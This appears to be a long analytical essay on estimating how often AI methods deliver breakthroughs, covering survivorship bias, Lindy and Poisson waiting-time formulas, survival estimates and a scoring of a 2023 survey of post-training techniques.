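A fairer sample of heralded methods would have to come from forecasts made at the time. The research firm Gartner publishes a dated list each year, its "hype cycle" of emerging technologies. From more than 2,000 technologies, Gartner (2016) picked those that showed promise of giving companies a strong competitive advantage within five to ten years. The ten years ended in August 2026, so the whole list is now due for scoring. "Competitive advantage" is vague, so a scorer would have to replace it with something observable for each entry. The resulting hit rate would also cover technologies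 of every kind, not just AI methods.

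## What forgetting failures does to the estimated rate

Forgetting the failures inflates the hit rate but not the arrival rate. Similarly, it inflates the average gain per method but not the gain per year. Suppose that over six years, researchers and companies promised large gains from ten methods. Three methods each delivered a compute-equivalent gain of 10, the other seven delivered none, and the gains multiply.

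| Estimate | All ten remembered | Only the successes remembered |
|---|---|---|
| Successes per year | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total gain per year | a factor of 3.2 | a factor of 3.2 |
| Hit rate | 30% | 100% |
| Typical gain from one heralded method | a factor of 2 | a factor of 10 |

Forgetting the failures changes only the last two rows, where the calculation divides by the number of methods tried. A forecaster who works from the dates of past successes can therefore forget every failure and still get the right rate. That forecaster could still get the rate wrong for other reasons, some unrelated to failures.

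### Counting today's candidates

A hit rate estimated from memory distorts a forecast most when the forecaster multiplies it by the number of methods under development. Suppose there are eight proposals for letting models learn on the job. At a hit rate of 100%, the forecaster would expect all eight to work. At 30%, the expected number of successes is 2.4. At 10%, which is closer to what the controlled tests of transformer modifications found, it is 0.8.

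The error is smaller if one success would be enough. If each of n proposals works with probability h, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

If eight proposals succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 94% at a hit rate of 30% and 57% at 10%. But proposals for solving the same problem often fail for the same reason. If all eight succeeded or failed together, the chance would be only 30% or 10%.

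*New Paradigms Won't Save You* contains an argument of this kind, separate from its estimate of the waiting time. Alexander expects AI companies to stay with language models as long as more computing power keeps improving them. If the improvement stops, he predicts "a few months of confusion" while the companies try the proposals they already have until one works.

How long the confusion lasts depends on the hit rate. Suppose a proper test takes three months and the companies can test five proposals at a time. The search then takes about 3.6 months on average if the hit rate is 30%, about 7 months if it is 10%, and more than two and a half years if it is 2%. Nobody knows the hit rate for ideas meant to replace the language model, and someone who remembers only the transformer and the reasoning models will probably guess too high. The tests would also have to use large enough models, since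 DeepSeek's reinforcement learning at first failed on small ones.

### Unhobbling, and gains measured on the winners

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based an influential forecast on past methods in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024). He called it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models would be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. The forecast adds up three sources of progress. Growth in training compute and better algorithms each contribute a factor of about three a year. The third source, which he calls "unhobbling", is the removal of obvious obstacles that keep a trained model from using abilities it already has.

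His example is a person who has to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail, including many who could solve the problem on paper. Language models were in that position until chain-of-thought prompting let them write out their steps. Aschenbrenner gives several more examples, most of them with a measure of the gain:

| Method | Evidence of the gain |
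|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Raters liked a small model's answers as much as those of an untreated model more than 100 times larger |
| Chain of thought | Worth more than 10 times the training compute on mathematics and reasoning |
| Scaffolds | GPT-4 solved about 2% of a set of software repairs alone, and 14% to 23% inside the coding agent Devin |
| Longer context | From 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to more than a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro |
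| Further training of GPT-4 | From about 50% to 72% on MATH, a test of competition problems |

He also cites the survey by Davidson and colleagues, in which such methods were typically worth 5 to 30 times the training compute. Every method in the table brought some gain, as did nearly all of those in the survey. These figures are a reasonable guide to the gain from a method that works, but they overstate the expected gain from a new method, which may not work. In the opening example, the successes gained a factor of 10, but the typical heralded method gained only 10^0.3, or about 2. For ten new methods, a forecast based on the successes alone gives a total gain of ten billion, while one based on the full record gives a thousand. Both totals are too high if the gains overlap, as they did in the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues.

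Remembering only the best results can also inflate the measured gains of the successes. Suppose ten methods each have a true gain of 2, and measurement errors typically make a gain look twice or half as large as it is. If people remember the three methods with the best results, those three will appear to have a gain of about 4. The winner of a prompt search looks better than it is for the same reason.

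Aschenbrenner's estimate for algorithms doesn't have this problem, because it comes from a trend. He cites research showing that the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, fell by a factor of about three a year between 2012 and 2021. Failed projects took up researchers' time during those years and slowed the trend, so anyone who extrapolates it has already allowed for those failures, even without knowing about them.

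He also expects AI companies to find a way around the shortage of new training text. He writes that a common pattern in deep learning is that, after much effort and many failed projects, "eventually some version of the obvious and simple thing just works". This claim about a hit rate is hard to check, because people notice when an obvious idea finally works, but there is no date on which anyone would record the failure of one that never has.

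A forecaster who lists only past successes can still be right. Aschenbrenner named three obstacles that future unhobbling might remove: models couldn't think for long, couldn't use a computer as people do, and started each job knowing nothing about it. He suggested that a small amount of reinforcement learning might teach models to plan and correct their errors, which would let them think for longer. OpenAI released its first reasoning model later that year, and reinforcement learning was central to it. He also suggested using very long context to give models the background to a job, but this has helped much less than he hoped. His specific diagnosis of what models lacked was probably better evidence that reasoning models would succeed than his list of earlier gains.

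### Gains from scale, and advances counted twice

A new method often arrives in a model that is also larger and trained on better data. Suppose this model performs as well as its predecessor would have with 100 times the compute. If it used 10 times the compute, the method contributed the remaining factor of 10. A historian who credits the method with the full factor of 100 will expect too much of the next method.

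One of Aschenbrenner's examples is free of this error. On METR's tasks for agents, the success rate rose from 5% for the GPT-4 base model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with better training, tools and scaffolds. All three figures come from the same base model, so extra pretraining can't explain the difference. The growth of context windows is weaker evidence, because Gemini 1.5 Pro differs from GPT-3 in many other ways.

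Dates can also help to distinguish a method's effect from that of other changes. In a discussion of *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, one contributor points out that the best-fitting lines show AI agents' time horizons starting to grow faster in February or March 2024. Reasoning models, the obvious explanation, don't fit, because OpenAI released its first, o1-preview, that September, and several models without built-in chain of thought are on the faster trend. Reinforcement learning from human feedback doesn't fit either, because OpenAI had used it since 2022.

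Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* comes closer to attributing faster progress to reasoning. Progress has sped up since 2023 on three of its four measures. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models fit best, with a one-off jump for reasoning models and then progress two to three times as fast. However, several other curves fit individual measures well. A company may also use a method internally, for example to produce training data, before releasing a model that depends on that method. Reasoning probably accounts for much of the acceleration, but a forecaster who treats the whole acceleration as the size of a typical breakthrough is likely to overestimate the next one.

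A forecaster can also double-count gains by adding future breakthroughs to a trend that already includes past ones. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* considers the objection that a massive new algorithm might push progress far above METR's trend, and replies that the trend already reflects some substantial advances. The trend may need new ones just to continue at the same pace. Only an advance larger or earlier than usual would justify a forecast above the trend.

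Counting one advance as several directly inflates the estimated arrival rate. Aschenbrenner lists chain of thought, scaffolds and tools separately, but describes scaffolding as an extended form of chain of thought, and most scaffolds exist to run tools. He also lists further training of GPT-4 separately from reinforcement learning from human feedback, although the two overlap. His list has six methods, including tools, or 1.5 a year over four years. Someone else could reasonably count four, or 1 a year. Alexander, by contrast, puts the transformer and the large language model in one entry.

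### Choosing the field after the success

People usually ask how often breakthroughs happen in a field that has just had one. A commenter on *A prior for technological discontinuities*, which proposes a way to estimate how often technologies improve in sudden jumps, explains why this is a problem. The commenter's team had investigated eight of the examples and, leaving out one doubtful case, found a jump in three of seven, or about 43%.

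The commenter nevertheless thought the true base rate was substantially lower. The team had looked at areas that seemed very promising, and counted an area as a success if any technology in it had jumped. Some areas were narrow, such as condoms, but others were broad, such as robotics, and had more chances to succeed because they contained many technologies.

"AI" is a broad area too. It includes language models, which have improved enormously, and household robots, which have improved more slowly. A forecaster who asked in 2005 how often AI would produce breakthroughs could not have known that language models would improve so much. If the forecaster looks back today and counts only advances in language models, the rate comes from an area chosen after it succeeded. That rate may still be useful for predicting progress in language models, which do have momentum now, but it is less useful for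 predicting whatever might replace them.

### Starting the clock at a landmark

The choice of period can matter just as much. Alexander's list has three landmarks between 2017 and 2026: the transformer in 2017, chatbots in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. That is 0.33 a year over nine years. But the period begins in 2017 only because a landmark happened then, so the first landmark was certain to be included and shouldn't count toward the rate. Counting only the two later landmarks gives 0.22 a year.

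To turn a rate into a forecast, suppose that landmarks follow a Poisson process, in which they arrive independently of one another at a constant average rate r. The chance of at least one in the next x years is

P = 1 − e^(−rx)

With r = 0.33, the chance of a new landmark within three years is 63%. With r = 0.22, it is 49%.

The correction matters more when the period is short. These are the results of starting the clock at each of the last five landmarks on the list:

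| Clock starts | Years to 2026 | Later landmarks | Chance within three years, counting only those | Chance if the starting landmark also counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 59 | 4 | 18% | 22% |
| 2010 | 16 | 3 | 43% | 53% |
| 2017 | 9 | 2 | 49% | 63% |
| 2022 | 4 | 1 | 53% | 78% |
| 2024 | 2 | 0 | 0% | 78% |

Two years is clearly too short a period, because nothing has happened since 2024 and nobody would forecast a zero chance on that basis. Even the corrected figures for the longer periods range from 18% to 53%, and the list gives no reason to prefer one starting date over another.

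*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains the correction with earthquakes in Chile. The country had earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in 2010, 2014 and 2015. If the record begins with the 2010 earthquake, that earthquake shows only that such events are possible. The evidence about the rate comes from the two later earthquakes and the seven years without one before the paper was written.

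Sevilla and Erdil also allow for not knowing the rate. Two events in twelve years are compatible with a true rate well above or below one in six, so they average over all possible rates, giving more weight to those that fit the record. If k events followed the starting one in T years, the chance of none in the next x years is

(T / (T + x))^k

For the earthquakes, T is 12, k is 2 and x is 7.5, which gives a 62% chance of another by 2030. Counting the 2010 earthquake as well would have given 77%.

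The same formula gives Alexander's list a 44% chance of a new landmark within three years, a little below the 49% from treating the rate as known. But for general use, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding one imaginary event, so that the formula still works when nothing has happened since the start. This raises k from 2 to 3 and the chance to 58%, the same as the forecaster would get by counting the omitted 2017 landmark instead. With so few events, the choice of starting assumptions can change the estimate as much as leaving out a landmark does.

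### Alexander's Lindy estimate

Alexander uses Lindy's law instead of counting landmarks. This is the rule of thumb that something will continue for about as long as it already has. In another essay, *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, he defends it as the default for someone who knows nothing about how a process works. For example, if a visitor to a geyser reads that it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, because the visitor would have to have arrived at the very end of an enormous wait. If it last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption in the next hour is quite likely.

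If the last advance of a given size came t years ago, the chance that the next one comes within x years is

P = x / (t + x)

The transformer is nine years old, so the chance of an equally large advance within three years is 3/(9 + 3), or 25%. In general, the chance is 25% when the forecast period is a third as long as the time since the last such advance, and 50% when the two are equal. For an advance as large as deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, the chance is 25% within a little over five years and 50% within sixteen. He concludes that even someone who thinks human-level AI needs another advance of this size should give it a 25% chance of arriving within three to five years.

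The nine-year wait for another transformer is a median, so there is a 50% chance that the wait will be longer. There is a 10% chance that it will exceed 81 years. The average wait under this formula is infinite, because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly.

Lindy's law looks very different from a Poisson process, where the time since the last event has no effect on the next. But Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, shows that the law arises even when the underlying rate is constant, provided the forecaster is uncertain what that rate is. Suppose every rate r seems equally plausible at first. With rate r, the chance of t years without an advance is e^(−rt), so a long silence makes high rates less plausible. The chance of another x years without one is the average of e^(−rx), weighted by e^(−rt):

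∫ e^(−rx) e^(−rt) dr / ∫ e^(−rt) dr = t / (t + x)

Subtracting this from 1 gives Alexander's formula. This is also Sevilla and Erdil's formula with k = 1, where the only event counted is the imaginary one.

Forgetting failures doesn't change the estimate, because the estimate doesn't use the number of methods tried. It also stays the same if a historian splits an old advance into several. The clock is meant to start at an advance, so the timing error doesn't arise.

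The estimate does depend on which advance the forecaster counts as the last one of its size. If reasoning models were as important as the transformer, t would be 2 instead of 9, and the chance of another such advance within three years would be 60% instead of 25%. Anyone who credits reasoning models with gains that came from scale is therefore likely to forecast the next great advance too soon.

Choosing a field after it has had a success can also distort the estimate. Suppose ten fields each have a great advance once every 20 years on average. The most recent advance in any of them will typically be about two years old. A forecaster who applies the formula to that field will predict a 50% chance that it has another advance within two years, when the true chance is under 10%. This is less of a worry for the transformer, which is nine years old, than for reasoning models.

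### When the rule applies

Physicists know Alexander's formula as Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, who used it to predict how long things would last, from Broadway plays to the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, argues that the two usual derivations are flawed. Once a person's age is known, predicting how long they will live depends on what else one knows about human lifespans. The fact that half the people at a baseball game are in the first half of their lives doesn't mean that a 60-year-old in the crowd has a 50% chance of reaching 120.

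In 1999 Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs owned by members of his physics department. For each of the six dogs over ten years old, he offered to bet Gott $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its age. Gott's rule gave each dog a 50% chance of doing so, and Caves offered odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, and by 2008 all six dogs had died.

The rule can also err in the other direction, giving a one-month-old baby a 2.5% chance of dying within about a day. In both cases people know roughly how long such lives last, but the rule doesn't use that knowledge. Caves concludes that the rule is the best available only when nobody can identify a natural time scale.

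Training a large model takes months and a doctorate takes a few years, but neither sets a clear limit on the wait for a new idea. The gaps between earlier landmarks may be more informative. The last four gaps on Alexander's list were 43, 7, 5 and 2 years, but his formula doesn't use them. If the short recent gaps reflect a real change, the next landmark of ordinary size should come sooner than his formula predicts.

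But the gaps depend on what the list leaves out. It has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so it omits two important successes: backpropagation, the standard way of computing how to adjust a network's weights, which researchers popularised in 1986, and the LSTM, introduced in 1997. People tend to remember recent middling advances and forget older ones, so a list made today will show the pace picking up even if it was steady.

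### Other base rates

Redwood Research estimates that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend, at least in automating software engineering, occur about once every ten years rather than every couple of years. This is a judgement, not a rate calculated from a list of breakthroughs, but over short periods it agrees closely with Alexander's estimate for an advance as large as the transformer.

| Within | Lindy, nine years since the last advance | Poisson, one advance every ten years |
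|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 10% | 10% |
| 3 years | 25% | 26% |
| 9 years | 50% | 59% |
| 30 years | 77% | 95% |

The two formulas differ mainly in the long run. A forecaster who is sure of the rate can be confident that the advance will come within a few decades, while one who is unsure must allow for a much longer wait. Over the next three years, the choice of formula hardly matters, but the definition of an advance matters a great deal. Redwood Research used its base rate to argue against a forecast of very powerful AI by early 2027, while Alexander used nearly the same probability to argue that people should take short timelines seriously. They disagree more about whether 25% is low or high than about the number itself.

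A contributor to the online forum LessWrong proposed forecasting continual learning from a base rate, instead of judging its chances by how much it would change the world. The contributor knew of no measured base rate for AI breakthroughs and thought there probably wasn't one. They also separated breakthroughs like the reasoning models from rarer shifts like the transformer, and didn't know which kind continual learning would need. That uncertainty alone could change the estimate severalfold.

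The proposal mentions the Wright brothers, who flew 69 days after a newspaper had predicted that aeroplanes would take at least a million years. The author concedes that such examples are cherry-picked and that there are thousands of failed moonshots for every success. The failures themselves don't distort an estimate of the arrival rate, but choosing aviation as an example because it succeeded so soon after the prediction does.

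### Harder discoveries and more researchers

All these calculations assume that advances don't become harder to find. If researchers discover the easy ideas first, the next landmark should take longer than the last. Alexander replies that fields also gain researchers over time, and that this usually keeps the time between advances about constant. The number of AI researchers has grown unusually fast, and he expects the growth to speed up once AI systems contribute to the research. He therefore thinks advances will come faster than Lindy's law predicts, and treats its waiting time as an upper bound.

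A simple model shows when the two effects balance. Suppose each landmark needs k times as much accumulated research as the one before, and that accumulated research doubles every d years. The gap between landmarks is then

gap = d × log₂ k

If each landmark needs four times as much research as the last and research doubles every five years, landmarks come every ten years, even as they get harder. The gap rises to twenty years if growth slows so that doubling takes ten years, and falls to two if AI systems shorten the doubling time to one year.

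So a constant gap requires research to keep growing exponentially, and a shorter gap requires the growth to speed up. AI already does a growing share of the research at the leading companies, which favours Alexander. But the model measures useful research, and ten times as many researchers may not produce ten times as much of it if they all need the same scarce chips to test their ideas. His upper bound holds only if useful research grows at least as fast as the difficulty.

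Redwood Research expects massive breakthroughs that push progress above its trend to become rarer as the field grows. When a thousand teams each make small improvements, good and bad luck average out, and the total grows smoothly. Redwood Research acknowledges that the argument is weaker if a few discoveries matter far more than the rest, because averaging does little to smooth out gains that large. The argument is also compatible with Alexander's view, since a larger field could make more discoveries in total while fewer of them stand out.

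Alexander also argues that the next paradigm will spread faster than the transformer did. He writes that the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went mostly into scaling up, and that companies now have the computers to do that. Faster spread would shorten the time between a new method's discovery and its effects, without changing how soon someone discovers it.

### Successes that nobody heralded

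People forget successes as well as failures, especially successes that nobody predicted. Suppose that, besides the ten heralded methods in the opening example, researchers quietly tried 190 others in the same six years, and two of these worked.

| | Delivered | Did not deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Heralded | 3 | 7 |
| Not heralded | 2 | 188 |

The true arrival rate is 5/6, or about 0.83 successes a year. A historian who remembers only the heralded successes will estimate it at 0.5, which makes progress look slower than it is. Under a Poisson process, this error lowers the estimated chance of at least one success in the next year from 57% to 39%.

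Forgetting the quiet successes doesn't offset forgetting the failures, because it lowers the estimated arrival rate of breakthroughs but doesn't change the estimated hit rate of heralded methods. A forecaster who forgets both may expect too few breakthroughs from the field as a whole and too much from each method in the news. Methods that deliver late distort the estimates further, because they are counted as failures for years.

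Some successes get little attention outside the field. The memory savings that made long context affordable together cut the memory needed by a factor of nearly 3,000 between 2023 and 2026. Specialists followed this work closely, but none of it is on Alexander's list. The unexplained acceleration of early 2024 might also have come from several improvements too small or too secret to become famous.

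People can also misunderstand what a well-known method achieved. Aschenbrenner complains that people thought of reinforcement learning from human feedback as a way to stop models from swearing, when it was what made them useful. Landmark lists correct the largest of these oversights because they are compiled in hindsight. A little-noticed success as large as the transformer would eventually be listed, but a dozen smaller ones that together mattered as much probably would not.

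For this reason, a count of famous methods is a poor guide to the overall speed of progress. A trend in measured performance includes the gains from every method that worked, including forgotten ones.

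## Methods that pay off late, and how to score a list fairly

The number of failures on a list depends on when you count. Agent loops were a disappointment in November 2023 and the basis of useful products two years later. Statisticians call a case right-censored if observation stops before the outcome has occurred. If a patient is alive when a medical trial ends, for example, the researchers know that the patient survived at least that long, but not how much longer the patient will live. A method that hasn't worked yet is similar, because it may still work after the count.

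### Ideas that waited decades

In July 1958 *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy expected Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, an early neural network, to lead to computers that could walk, talk, see, write and reproduce themselves. Eleven years later, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections can't learn some very simple distinctions, and anyone who scored the perceptron in 1970 would have called it a failure. Networks with more layers can learn them, but most researchers had no good way to train such networks before backpropagation became popular in 1986. Even then they lacked the data and computing power for large ones. In 2012 a deep network trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs with two graphics cards won the ImageNet competition by a wide margin.

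The mixture of experts took more than 25 years to become important. Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed it in 1991 and tested it on telling vowels apart. Using only a few of the experts at a time brings little benefit until running the whole network takes too much computation. Google researchers applied the method to very large language models in 2017, once they could spread the experts across many chips and keep all the chips busy. DeepSeek-V3, the model DeepSeek used to build R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *DeepSeek-R1*.

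Neural networks needed another method and more compute before they paid off, and mixtures of experts needed larger models. Other methods need a model that is already capable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that chain of thought works only in models above a certain size, and this size is falling as developers train models for it. Sometimes only the settings were wrong. Gundlach and colleagues mention that researchers long considered SGD, an older optimiser, inherently worse than Adam for training transformers, until a later study found settings that nearly closed the gap.

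### A survival estimate

Suppose researchers propose ten methods. Two pay off in year 1 and two in year 3. Observers follow three others for only two years, and the last three for the full three years, without seeing any success. Counting successes among all ten methods gives 4 in 10, or 40%, but this treats the three methods followed for only two years as failures. Leaving those three out gives 4 in 7, or 57%, which is too high because it ignores that they went two years without paying off.

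The Kaplan–Meier estimate, a standard tool in medical research, uses each record for as long as it lasts. The chance that a method has still not paid off by time t is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of methods observers are still following in year i that have not yet paid off, dᵢ is the number that pay off that year, and the product runs over all years up to t. Two of ten methods pay off in year 1, giving a factor of 0.8. None pay off in year 2, and three then drop out of view. Two of the remaining five pay off in year 3, giving a factor of 0.6. The product is 0.48, so the estimated chance of paying off within three years is 1 − 0.48, or 52%.

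In effect, the calculation gives each of the three missing methods the same 40% chance of success in year 3 as the five that observers could still see. That adds 1.2 expected successes to the four known ones, for a total of 5.2 in 10.

This assumption is often wrong. It is reasonable if the three methods are simply newer than the rest. But observers may have lost track of them because their inventors gave up, and abandoned methods are probably less likely to pay off than those still being developed. If their chance in year 3 were 10% instead of 40%, the estimate would fall to 43%. If another invention had made them pointless, they could never pay off, and the plain 40% would be right. The estimate can also be too low, because newer methods start with better models and more compute.

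Ten methods are also a small sample. The usual formula gives the 52% a standard error of 19 percentage points, so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 89%. And three years of records can't show whether a method will succeed if it takes as long as the neural network did.

### A list from before the outcomes

Agent loops, prompt search, retrieval and long context can't show how often promising methods succeed, because they were chosen in hindsight as examples of failure.

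To keep the scoring fair, the scorer should choose a list written before the outcomes were known, without first checking how well its entries did. The scorer should then decide what will count as success and score every entry on dates fixed in advance.

The December 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues is a convenient list to score because it has a date and puts numbers on most of its claims. But nearly every technique in it had already worked in at least one paper, and it wasn't a list of heralded methods. Scoring it therefore shows how well published gains last, but gives little evidence of how often bold promises come true. Davidson and colleagues also warn that researchers tend to choose tests that favor their own methods, and that the highest gains may come from comparisons with weak baselines.

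Suppose we score each technique in December 2026, three years after the survey. A technique scores a "clear gain" if tests from 2025 or 2026 show that it still helps in roughly its 2023 form, and "in training" if its benefit now comes mostly from how developers train models. The claimed gains are compute-equivalent gains.

| Technique | Gain claimed in 2023 | Standing in late 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
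| Web browsing (WebGPT) | Over 13 | Search still prevents most errors on news questions | Clear gain |
| AlphaCode's sampling and selection of programs | About 6 | Used in systems with gold-medal scores | Clear gain |
| Learning from a teacher model | About 10 | More than doubled a small model's programming score | Clear gain |
| Instruction tuning with human feedback (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | Standard practice, with a similar pattern of gains | Clear gain |
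| Calculators and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 | Developers train models to use tools | In training |
| Chain of thought | Over 9 | Leading models reason by default | In training |
| Agents | Over 10 | Effective after training on whole tasks | In training |
| Models writing their own training data | Over 22 | Reinforcement learning with automatic checks does a similar job | In training |
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | Over 26 on one set of tests | Often lowers the scores of reasoning models | Little or none |
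| Majority voting, combined with data cleaning | Over 2,000 in mathematics | Voting gains level off early or turn negative | Little or none |
| Data cleaning | About 5 in science, over 67 in mathematics | Standard practice, but estimates of the gain vary widely | Unclear |
| A verifier that rates finished answers | Over 26 | Still in use, with little recent evidence on its separate effect | Unclear |
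| A verifier that rates each step | About 8 | Widely used after early setbacks | Unclear |
| Retrieval built into the network | Over 43 on one test, almost none on others | Most products put retrieved text in the prompt instead | Unclear |
| Tree of thoughts | No estimate | Still under study | Unclear |
| Parsel (building programs from separate functions) | No estimate | Too little recent evidence | Unclear |

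Four techniques show a clear gain, four live on in training, two bring little or nothing, and six are unclear.

The evidence for learning from a teacher is especially direct. Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, trained a small Nvidia model on 1.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Its score on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, rose from 130 to 280 points out of 600. On another programming test, the small model scored 70.7%, slightly above the teacher's 69.5%, although Davidson and colleagues had thought the technique would help only models smaller than their teacher.

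Human feedback still helps mainly with following instructions, as it did in 2023. InstructGPT became far better at following instructions but barely improved on many other tests. The last stage of R1's training, which used reinforcement learning on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks, raised its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general instructions, from 62.1 to 87.6, but raised its score on AIME problems only from 78.1 to 79.8.

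### Baselines for prompts

Chain of thought and few-shot prompting are hard to score because the baseline without them has become unreliable. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* that researchers usually get this baseline by asking a model for the final answer alone, but many models write out their reasoning anyway. The team therefore also used a forced baseline, in which they wrote the opening of the answer themselves and cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens.

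The team ran its most accurate model, Qwen4-Max, with reasoning mode switched off. Chain of thought raised the model's score on competition mathematics by 2.7 points over the requested baseline and by 16.0 points over the forced one. In the requested baseline, the model was asked for the answer alone but still wrote long answers to 79% of the questions. If those answers already benefit fully from reasoning, only the other 21% can show a gain. The expected gain is then 0.21 × 16.0, or 3.4 points, which is close to the measured 2.7. Users can't switch reasoning off in the current flagship models of three leading developers, so the size of the gain for those models depends entirely on how the tester constructs the baseline.

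The claimed gain was weakly supported even in 2023. The figure of more than 9 came from Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. In an appendix, Davidson and colleagues repeated the estimate with another family of models and got between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. The eighth estimate was meaningless because the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

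The measured effect of solved examples also depends on the baseline. On GSM8K, five examples that showed only the answers lowered accuracy by 5.67 points on the requested baseline and raised it by 2.87 points on the forced one. The examples apparently taught the models to answer briefly, since the share of long answers fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Skipping the reasoning lowered accuracy more than the examples raised it.

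Examples with worked steps can hurt too. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three small models from 2024. Mathstral, which specialises in mathematics, scored 83.8% on GSM8K given only the question, and at most 74.2% with worked examples from the dataset. Llama 3.1, a general model, improved from 67.3% to as much as 80.3% with examples, but "Let's think step by step" did slightly better, at 81.4%. DeepSeek warns users of R1 that examples consistently make it worse.

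### Majority voting

In majority voting, a model answers the same question many times and submits its most common answer. This works well if the wrong answers differ from one another. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time and gives each of twelve wrong answers 5% of the time. With enough votes, the right answer will almost certainly win. But if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time, the model will almost certainly submit that one, and its chance of being right falls from 40% with a single answer to nearly zero with voting.

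Reasoning seems to push models towards the second case. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in the same models. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Giving more weight to confident answers didn't reliably help. *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge* (2025) found that the gains from voting level off early in modern models and sometimes reverse. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting worsened small models' results on most hard science problems.

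Davidson and colleagues partly foresaw this. They suggested that majority voting and picking the best-rated of several answers might be "one time gains" with little room for improvement. They expected more from tools, agents and models that generate training data, and these later improved a great deal.

### Three verdicts on one technique

The history of choosing among many candidate programs shows how much the scoring date matters. DeepMind's AlphaCode wrote thousands of programs for each problem, grouped those that behaved alike and submitted one from each of the largest groups. The survey attributes a gain of about 6 to six techniques combined, but five of them changed how the model was trained. The sixth was the grouping, which lowered the share of problems solved from 12.4% to 12.2% in a test with 1,000 programs per problem.

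*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more elaborate version that OpenAI used at the 2024 IOI. The system scored 213 points with 50 submissions per problem, while 50 random choices from the same programs would have scored 156 on average. But a later model, o3, scored 395.64 without this method. OpenAI submitted the 50 programs, out of about a thousand, for which o3 had used the most computation. The model had learned in training to check its own work, for example by writing a slow but simple program and comparing the results. OpenAI concluded that hand-built selection was no longer needed.

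A scorer in February 2025 would probably have called the technique obsolete. That October, *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) used grouping and ranking to bring an open model to a gold-medal score on the 2025 problems. Ficek and colleagues then added feedback. In each of five rounds, their system submits ten varied programs and shows the model the scores. The small Nvidia model, which scored 291 with a single program after all its training, reached 468 with this system. Part of that gain comes from having 50 attempts instead of one, but 108 points came after the first round. A larger model with a similar system scored 535.4 on the 2026 problems under the contestants' time and submission limits, compared with 498.27 for the best human.

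Verifiers that rate each step of a solution may also be a late success. DeepSeek gave up on them for large-scale training, partly because the verifier itself would have needed retraining, according to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026). By August 2026, *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) described them as widely used, including in reinforcement learning. *EST-PRM* (2026) tested five and found that changes that don't affect a solution's correctness, such as adding extra steps, can distort their ratings. Wide use suggests a late success but doesn't measure a gain, so the score remains "unclear".

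Tree of thoughts is unclear for a different reason. Researchers are still developing tree search, as the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows, but they tend to compare tree-search methods with each other. *Beyond Fixed Budgets* (Mahila, Maurya and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods under the same token limits on small Llama models. At 3,000 tokens per problem, one gave no answer to as many as 74% of competition problems. The other produced answers quickly but used about 2,000 tokens whatever the limit, because it had discarded the branches it could have explored next. Neither result shows how tree search compares with one long answer of the same length.

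### Dividing the credit

When a method works only after better training, its share of the credit depends on what the scorer holds fixed. Two cases have the four measurements needed to calculate that share. The first is the agent loop on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, where GPT-4 is the better-trained model and GPT-3.5 is the weaker one. A model without a loop can't act in ALFWorld, so it scores zero. The second is the small Nvidia model on the 2025 IOI, where the method is to write 200 programs instead of one and keep the best score on each part of a problem.

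| | Agent loop (% of chores done) | 200 programs (points out of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, no method | 0 | 130 |
| Old model with the method | 7.5 | 272 |
| New model, no method | 0 | 291 |
| New model with the method | 48.5 | 461 |
| Method's credit, measured on the old model | 7.5 | 142 |
| Method's credit, measured on the new model | 48.5 | 170 |
| Average of the two | 28 | 156 |

For the 200 programs, the choice hardly matters. Training and sampling each help a lot on their own, and only 28 of the 331 points gained require both. For the agent loop, the credit ranges from 7.5 to 48.5 points, because most of the gain requires both the loop and the better model. The average is a common compromise, but it is only a convention, because no experiment can determine each part's share of a gain that neither produces alone.

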